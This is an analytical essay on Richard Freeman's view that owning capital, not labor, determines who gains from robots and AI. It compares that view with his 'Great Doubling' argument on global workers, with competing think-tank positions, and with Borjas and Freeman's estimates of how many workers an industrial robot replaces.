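The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank that focuses on workers, believes the main problem is the imbalance of power between workers and employers. In its paper *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (2024), Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer argued that technology has little to do with slow wage growth. They blamed deliberate policies that reduced workers' bargaining power by weakening unions, letting the minimum wage erode and tolerating high unemployment. Workers have bargaining power when they can get better terms because they have alternatives to the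 deal on offer.

In their account, employers have power over pay even where many firms compete for staff. Changing jobs can mean a new commute, different child care and another health insurer, so an employer can pay somewhat less than a worker is worth without losing her. Their best evidence is the late 1990s, when the internet spread and productivity growth accelerated, yet most workers' wages grew well because unemployment was low. If new technology were enough to hold down pay, wages should have grown slowly in those years.

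This is good evidence that a tight labor market can outweigh the effects of new technology. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the machines of the 1990s could not do most office work on their own. The effects of employers' power and of technology are also hard to separate. Bivens and Zipperer themselves wrote that powerful employers often use technology to take more of a firm's output at workers' expense, and a worker whom software can replace has less bargaining power.

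Freeman accepted part of this diagnosis. In 2014 he named weaker unions, trade and immigration among the causes of inequality and noted that countries with strong labor institutions were less unequal. But he doubted that unions or welfare programs could shift income back to labor while robots were becoming better substitutes for workers. By 2024 he accepted strong unions as a second-best solution, and said the weakest position is to have neither a share of the capital nor an organized way to express one's interests.

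The third law in its conditional form applies even when technology is not the cause. If a company raises its profits by underpaying its staff, the extra money also goes to its shareholders. The two sides are closest to agreeing about the worst case. At a webinar in May 2026, the Economic Policy Institute (2026) said it had a low level of alarm about AI, but its answer to unprecedented job loss and devaluation of labor was that "ownership has to be redistributed."

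Other economists would change the technology itself. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) imagined three AI tools for aircraft mechanics. One gives such detailed instructions that an airline can replace trained mechanics with "any kid with a screwdriver." Another helps trained mechanics diagnose harder faults, and a third teaches them to maintain spacecraft. All three could raise productivity, but the first would make the mechanics' expertise less valuable, while the third would create demand for new expertise.

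They concluded that automation always lowers labor's share in the affected sector but can raise or lower wages. Only technology that creates new tasks is clearly good for workers. They argued that companies invest too little in it, partly because automation looks more profitable and partly because AI researchers treat machines that surpass all human abilities as the highest goal. Their nine proposals include changing a tax code that favors investment in automation, giving workers more say, and protecting workers' expertise from uncompensated use.

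The authors expect AI to be more useful as a collaborator than as a replacement because an automated system must be almost flawless, while an expert can catch an assistant's mistakes. That advantage shrinks as AI becomes more reliable, so Freeman expected workers who complement the machines to gain only for a time. He was not opposed to steering technology, and in 2016 he suggested changing corporate governance to give workers more influence over how firms introduce it. If workers could charge companies for using their expertise to train AI, they would in effect own part of the AI that replaces them.

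The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favors rapid innovation, rejected the whole approach. *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor*, its reply to Acemoglu and his co-authors, argues that much of the growth in living standards has come from doing old tasks with fewer people. On this view, a policy that favored new tasks over saving labor would have kept farmers planting by hand instead of with tractors. Automation also removes jobs that many people find exhausting or dull.

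ITIF cites official figures showing that about 66 percent of workers displaced from jobs they had held for at least three years had found work again. Most of those now in full-time jobs earned at least as much as before. These figures support Freeman's view that displaced people usually find other jobs, but they are less reassuring about pay, because the earnings comparison leaves out the roughly one third who were not employed and those who could find only part-time work.

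Freeman would agree with much of ITIF's case for growth. He wrote that robots could lighten people's workload and help solve global problems. But higher output per person does not determine how much of it workers receive. He also doubted the argument that inequality is worth accepting for the sake of innovation. In 2014 he wrote that this argument had some plausibility when taxes were high and wages relatively equal, but little after three decades of income shifting from the middle class to the very rich.

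### What the diagnosis implies

Freeman's analysis implies that more people should own capital, but he estimated that extending profit-sharing and employee stock ownership might add only about 5 percent to median income. Among workers who already had such arrangements, profit-sharing typically added 4 to 5 percent to earnings. The median stockholding was worth 23 percent of a year's salary, so a 5 percent return on it would add only about 1 percent. He considered this useful if wages were rising but inadequate if they were stagnant or falling. He therefore also looked to pension funds and sovereign wealth funds, which invest public money, to give people a stake in the whole economy. A worker who lost 10 percent of a $50,000 salary would need about $100,000 in assets earning 5 percent a year to replace the lost $5,000. Norway's fund held $193,000 per citizen in 2017, but the government spends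 most of the proceeds on public services. Pension savings usually pay out only after retirement, too late to replace lost wages. Alaska's oil fund pays residents directly, but Freeman reported yearly payments ranging from $331 in 1984 to $3,269 in 2008, all less than $5,000.

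## How the argument relates to the Great Doubling

Ten years before he wrote about robots, Freeman made a similar argument about workers in China, India and the former Soviet bloc, whose countries had joined the world economy at almost the same time. In that argument, they were the cheap substitutes for existing workers. He presented it in November 2004, according to the Center for Global Development's *Doubling the Global Workforce* (2004).

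Freeman does not mention the Great Doubling in his 2016 essay on robots or in the 2018 paper. The 2014 article *Who owns the robots rules the world* comes closer, naming trade and immigration from populous low-wage countries as causes of inequality, but it lists them separately from technology. The link between his two arguments is therefore an inference from the reasoning they share.

Other economists make a similar comparison openly. Fortune (2026) quotes Torsten Slok of Apollo, who wrote that AI "is following the same playbook" as the "China shock", the disruption that Chinese competition brought to American industry. Slok's comparison is narrower than Freeman's argument, which concerns capital per worker worldwide.

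### Twice the workers, little more capital

In *The new global labor market*, Freeman (2008) asked readers to imagine a mad economist who cloned the American workforce. Twice as many people would apply to the same businesses, so wages would fall and unemployment would rise. If the country's capital doubled too, demand for labor would rise to match and workers would be no worse off. So the effect of new workers depends on how much capital comes with them.

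About 960 million people worked in the global economy in 1980, according to The Globalist's *What Really Ails Europe (and America)* (2010). Population growth had raised the number to 1.46 billion by 2000, and workers in countries new to the global economy brought it to 2.93 billion. The Economic Policy Institute's *The great doubling* reports Freeman's estimate that 760 million of these new workers were in China, 440 million in India and 260 million in the former Soviet bloc.

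Freeman estimated each country's capital by adding up its past investment. He concluded that the newcomers had reduced the global capital-labor ratio to 61 percent of what it would otherwise have been. The 2008 article gives this figure for 2001, and *Labor Market Imbalances* gives it for 2000. The Globalist gives 55 to 60 percent, but words it as if the ratio had fallen by that much. It must mean that the ratio fell to that level, because doubling the number of workers would have cut the ratio by only half even if the newcomers had brought no capital. The 61 percent figure implies that they brought about 22 percent as much capital as the existing economies had.

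India and China were poor, and China had destroyed some of its capital under Mao. The Soviet bloc had invested heavily, but mostly in military goods and heavy industry, and much of its equipment was outdated or too polluting to be worth using. Freeman (2007) summed up the result as a "Shortage of Capital!" in *Globalisation and Developing Labour Market Problems*, a talk he gave in Australia. He was answering forecasts that the retirement of the baby boomers would leave the United States short of workers.

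Scarce capital gave employers bargaining power. They could move production to a low-wage country, import from one, or threaten to do either. At a Harvard conference on the end of textile quotas, union leaders from Central America reported that clothing firms were ordering employees to work extra hours for no extra pay and threatening to move to China if they refused. The threat was believable because Central American wages were three to four times China's. According to Freeman, a Chinese researcher replied that the jobs were going to people much poorer than the Central Americans, which reduced world poverty.

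Freeman expected the capital shortage to end. But even though China was saving 40 to 50 percent of its income, he thought the capital-labor ratio would take about three decades to return to its old level, and longer to reach the level it would have had without the new workers.

### New workers and new robots in one model

An example, which is an illustration and not Freeman's, shows how far the two arguments run together. Suppose that

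output = K^(1/3) × (L + R)^(2/3)

where K is ordinary capital, L is the number of workers and R is the number of robots, each of which does exactly one worker's job. Competition pays every input what its last unit adds to output. At first there are no robots and output is 100. Then as many robots arrive as there are workers, and later K doubles.

| | Output | Workers' pay | Robots' earnings | Income from K | Workers' share |
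|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 66.7 | 0 | 33.3 | 2/3 |
| Robots arrive, K fixed | 158.7 | 52.9 | 52.9 | 52.9 | 1/3 |
| K doubles | 200 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 1/3 |

When the robots arrive, wages fall by about 21 percent and human labor's share halves. The return on K rises by 59 percent, which gives investors a reason to build more of it. Once K has doubled, the return and wages are back to their original levels, but human labor's share stays at one third.

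The numbers are the same if the newcomers are people instead of robots, and the original workers still lose 21 percent of their pay until capital catches up. But the earnings in the third column now go to the new workers as wages. Labor still receives two thirds of world income, and total pay rises from 66.7 to 105.8 even before K grows. With robots, the same 52.9 goes to whoever owns them. More investment can therefore undo most of the harm from doubling the human workforce, but with robots it restores wages and leaves income as unequally divided as it was before the investment.

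A standard model without a separate place for robots makes the two arguments look inconsistent. It has only capital and labor, and the ratio of capital income to labor income moves in proportion to

(K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. Suppose labor starts with two thirds of income and capital per worker falls to 61 percent of its old level, as in the Great Doubling. If σ is 0.5, labor's share drops to about 55 percent. If σ is 2, it rises to about 72 percent. Now suppose machines per worker double instead. Labor's share rises to 80 percent if σ is 0.5 and falls to about 59 percent if σ is 2.

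Less capital per worker lowers wages whatever the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ), so Freeman's basic claim about the Great Doubling holds. But it lowers labor's share of income only if σ is below one, while more machines per worker lower that share only if σ is above one. Freeman assumes that σ is high and rising when he warns about robots.

The conflict disappears if robots count as labor, as Freeman treated them in 2018. Robots then reduce the amount of ordinary capital per worker, human or mechanical, as the Chinese and Indian workforces did. However, this works only for machines that can do a job more or less alone. A machine that needs an operator still counts as capital, and more machines of that kind would raise wages.

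### How many workers is a robot worth?

Freeman and George Borjas, a Harvard economist known for his research on immigration, tested the idea that robots act as extra workers. Their 2019 working paper, *From Immigrants to Robots*, compared robots with immigrants to the United States, not with workers in China or India. In the example's notation, they estimated how many workers each R should count for.

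They combined data on shipments of industrial robots to American industries from 2004 to 2016 with census surveys containing 19.5 million observations of individual workers. They then compared 25 industries, state by state and year by year. Robots were unevenly spread across industries. In 2016 there were 12.3 for every 100 workers in car manufacturing and almost none in textiles or construction.

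A simple comparison would understate the harm to existing workers, because firms have more reason to buy robots where wages are high and immigrants tend to go where pay is good. Borjas and Freeman therefore used robot shipments to the same industries in Germany and Japan to isolate the growth in robots that came from better technology. They predicted where new immigrants would work based on where people from the same countries had worked in 1970.

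One more robot per 100 workers lowered hourly earnings in an industry by about 1.2 percent and employment by about 2.5 percent. A one-percentage-point rise in the immigrant share lowered the earnings of American-born workers by about 0.4 percent. If an immigrant is about as productive as an existing worker, a robot is equal to three workers based on the wage results and two to three based on the employment results. The estimates reach three to four for some groups, including the less educated.

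These numbers also explain why firms buy robots. By the paper's rough calculation, a robot system costs $100,000 to $150,000 to install and $50,000 a year to run, while an average worker costs $75,000 a year. A system that replaces two people pays for itself in less than two years.

The results for college graduates do not fit the model. Their earnings rose by about 1.1 percent with each additional robot per 100 workers, while immigration lowered their pay slightly. Industrial robots thus act like extra workers who compete with welders, but like ordinary capital that helps engineers. Freeman's larger claim requires AI to compete with engineers too, which these data cannot test because they leave out software.

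There are other reasons for caution. About 90 percent of the robots went to manufacturers, and the data do not show which states received them. The authors counted robots without adjusting for quality. They also treated each industry in each state as a separate labor market, so they missed what happened when displaced workers looked for jobs elsewhere. They concluded that there were too few robots by the mid-2010s to disrupt the American labor market, but that continued exponential growth in their number could disrupt it.

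### Competition for skilled work

In both arguments Freeman rejected the idea that education would protect workers. In the early 1990s, supporters of the North American Free Trade Agreement told Americans that Mexico would take low-skilled jobs and the United States would gain skilled ones. The same reasoning seemed to apply even more strongly to China and India, whose workers had less schooling on average than Mexico's.

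Freeman answered that a country's success in high technology depends on its total number of scientists and engineers, not the number per person. A large, poor country can therefore compete at the frontier while most of its people remain unskilled. He called this "human resource leapfrogging." The American share of the world's university students had fallen from about 30 percent in 1970 to about 12 percent in 2006. More than 750 multinational firms had set up research centers in China.

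Freeman cited a 2004 article by the economist Paul Samuelson to show that such competition could harm a rich country. Suppose a country exports 100 units of software, each of which buys 10 shirts. If a new competitor's sales halve the price of software, those exports buy 500 shirts instead of 1,000, although the country's programmers are as productive as ever. Some of them must also move to industries with fewer good jobs. Freeman sided with Samuelson against trade specialists, who replied that they knew this could happen in theory but that it never would in practice.

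The clearest link between the two arguments is the trade model of Ralph Gomory and William Baumol, which Freeman later applied to robots. As Freeman first described the model, a poor country's progress always benefits a rich one, and harm arises only between countries at similar levels of development. He thought this reassurance no longer held because China had moved into advanced industries.

The analogy between robots and a rival country is weaker when the gains from automation stay at home. In Samuelson's example, the country that exports software loses overall because foreign buyers benefit from the lower price. If American software replaces American accountants, the accountants lose but their customers and the software's owners gain, and most of those people may live in the same country. If they do, its government has more income to redistribute. A country that rents its AI from abroad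 is closer to Samuelson's case.

### Threats, time and remedies

The option to move a job abroad gives an employer the same kind of bargaining power as the option to automate it. Suppose a worker earns $20 an hour and a factory in China could do the work for $15, shipping included. The employer can push pay toward $15 without moving the job. Freeman described the same limit on pay for machines in the Social Europe interview *Why In The Digital Economy Workers Should Own More Company Shares*, arguing that an accountant cannot earn more than the cost of a machine that does the job equally well.

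But the ceiling set by Chinese workers rises over time, while the one set by robots falls. Chinese workers became more expensive as their country grew richer, and their real urban earnings more than doubled between 1990 and 2002. The Boston Consulting Group figures that Freeman cited imply that the real cost of a robotic system falls 5.7 percent a year, which would halve it in about 12 years. In the example, the Chinese factory's $15 would rise to as much as $30 in a decade or so, ending the threat, while a machine's $15 would fall to about $7.50.

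Freeman estimated that the transition caused by the Great Doubling would last 40 to 50 years. If Chinese wages kept doubling every decade, they would approach the American level of 2008 in about 30 years and reach parity about two decades later. He has set no such limit for robots, since factories can keep making them after the global economy has absorbed all the new workers.

Robots can also take jobs that foreign workers cannot do from abroad. Business experts told Freeman that firms could eventually send digital work overseas, but such work made up only about 10 percent of American employment. A worker in Bangalore cannot drive a taxi in Boston, so Freeman could recommend higher minimum wages in 2008 and expect few job losses. A self-driving car can replace the Boston driver, and a higher minimum wage gives employers more reason to make that switch.

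This difference helps explain why his remedies changed. In 2008 Freeman recommended trade unions, higher minimum wages, tax credits for low earners, public services such as health insurance, and spending on science. "Shared capitalist arrangements", which give employees part of their firm's profits, were only one item on his list. Six years later broad ownership had become his only solution. In the interview with Social Europe he ranked employee ownership first, then more say for ordinary people over how pension and sovereign wealth funds invest, and then stronger labor law. Much the same political fear lay behind both sets of remedies, since his bad scenario for the Great Doubling already had a global "superelite" ruling over a mass of struggling poor.

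### How the first forecast turned out

The forecast for Chinese wages has been largely accurate. China's National Bureau of Statistics put average annual pay in urban workplaces outside the private sector at about 9,300 yuan in 2000, 36,500 in 2010 and 97,400 in 2020. Prices rose by roughly a quarter in each decade, so real pay roughly tripled in the first decade and doubled in the second. Private firms paid less, but their wages rose quickly too.

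The threat to other poor countries faded faster than Freeman's account of a long transition suggested. According to The Globalist, he argued that Mexico could not compete with China in manufacturing as long as Chinese wages were about a quarter of Mexican wages. By 2016, Chinese factory workers earned $3.60 an hour and Mexican factory workers $2.10, according to the research firm Euromonitor International.

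It is too early to judge the forecast for capital, because the 30 years that began in 2000 end in 2030. For the capital-labor ratio to recover in that time, capital has to grow about 1.7 percentage points a year faster than the workforce. China has helped by investing more than 40 percent of its output in most years since 2004. But some of that money built apartments that stand empty, which count as capital without making any worker more productive.

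Labor's share of income gives the Great Doubling less support. The share rose slightly in the 11 countries that Autor and Kausik compared with the United States, although a doubled world workforce should have pushed it down in every open economy. The American share fell, and was still falling in 2026, long after Chinese labor had become more expensive. Automation or weak American labor institutions could explain this more easily than competition from China.

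According to *Who owns the robots rules the world*, labor's share of income in China itself dropped hugely during a period of rapid growth when workers' real pay multiplied.
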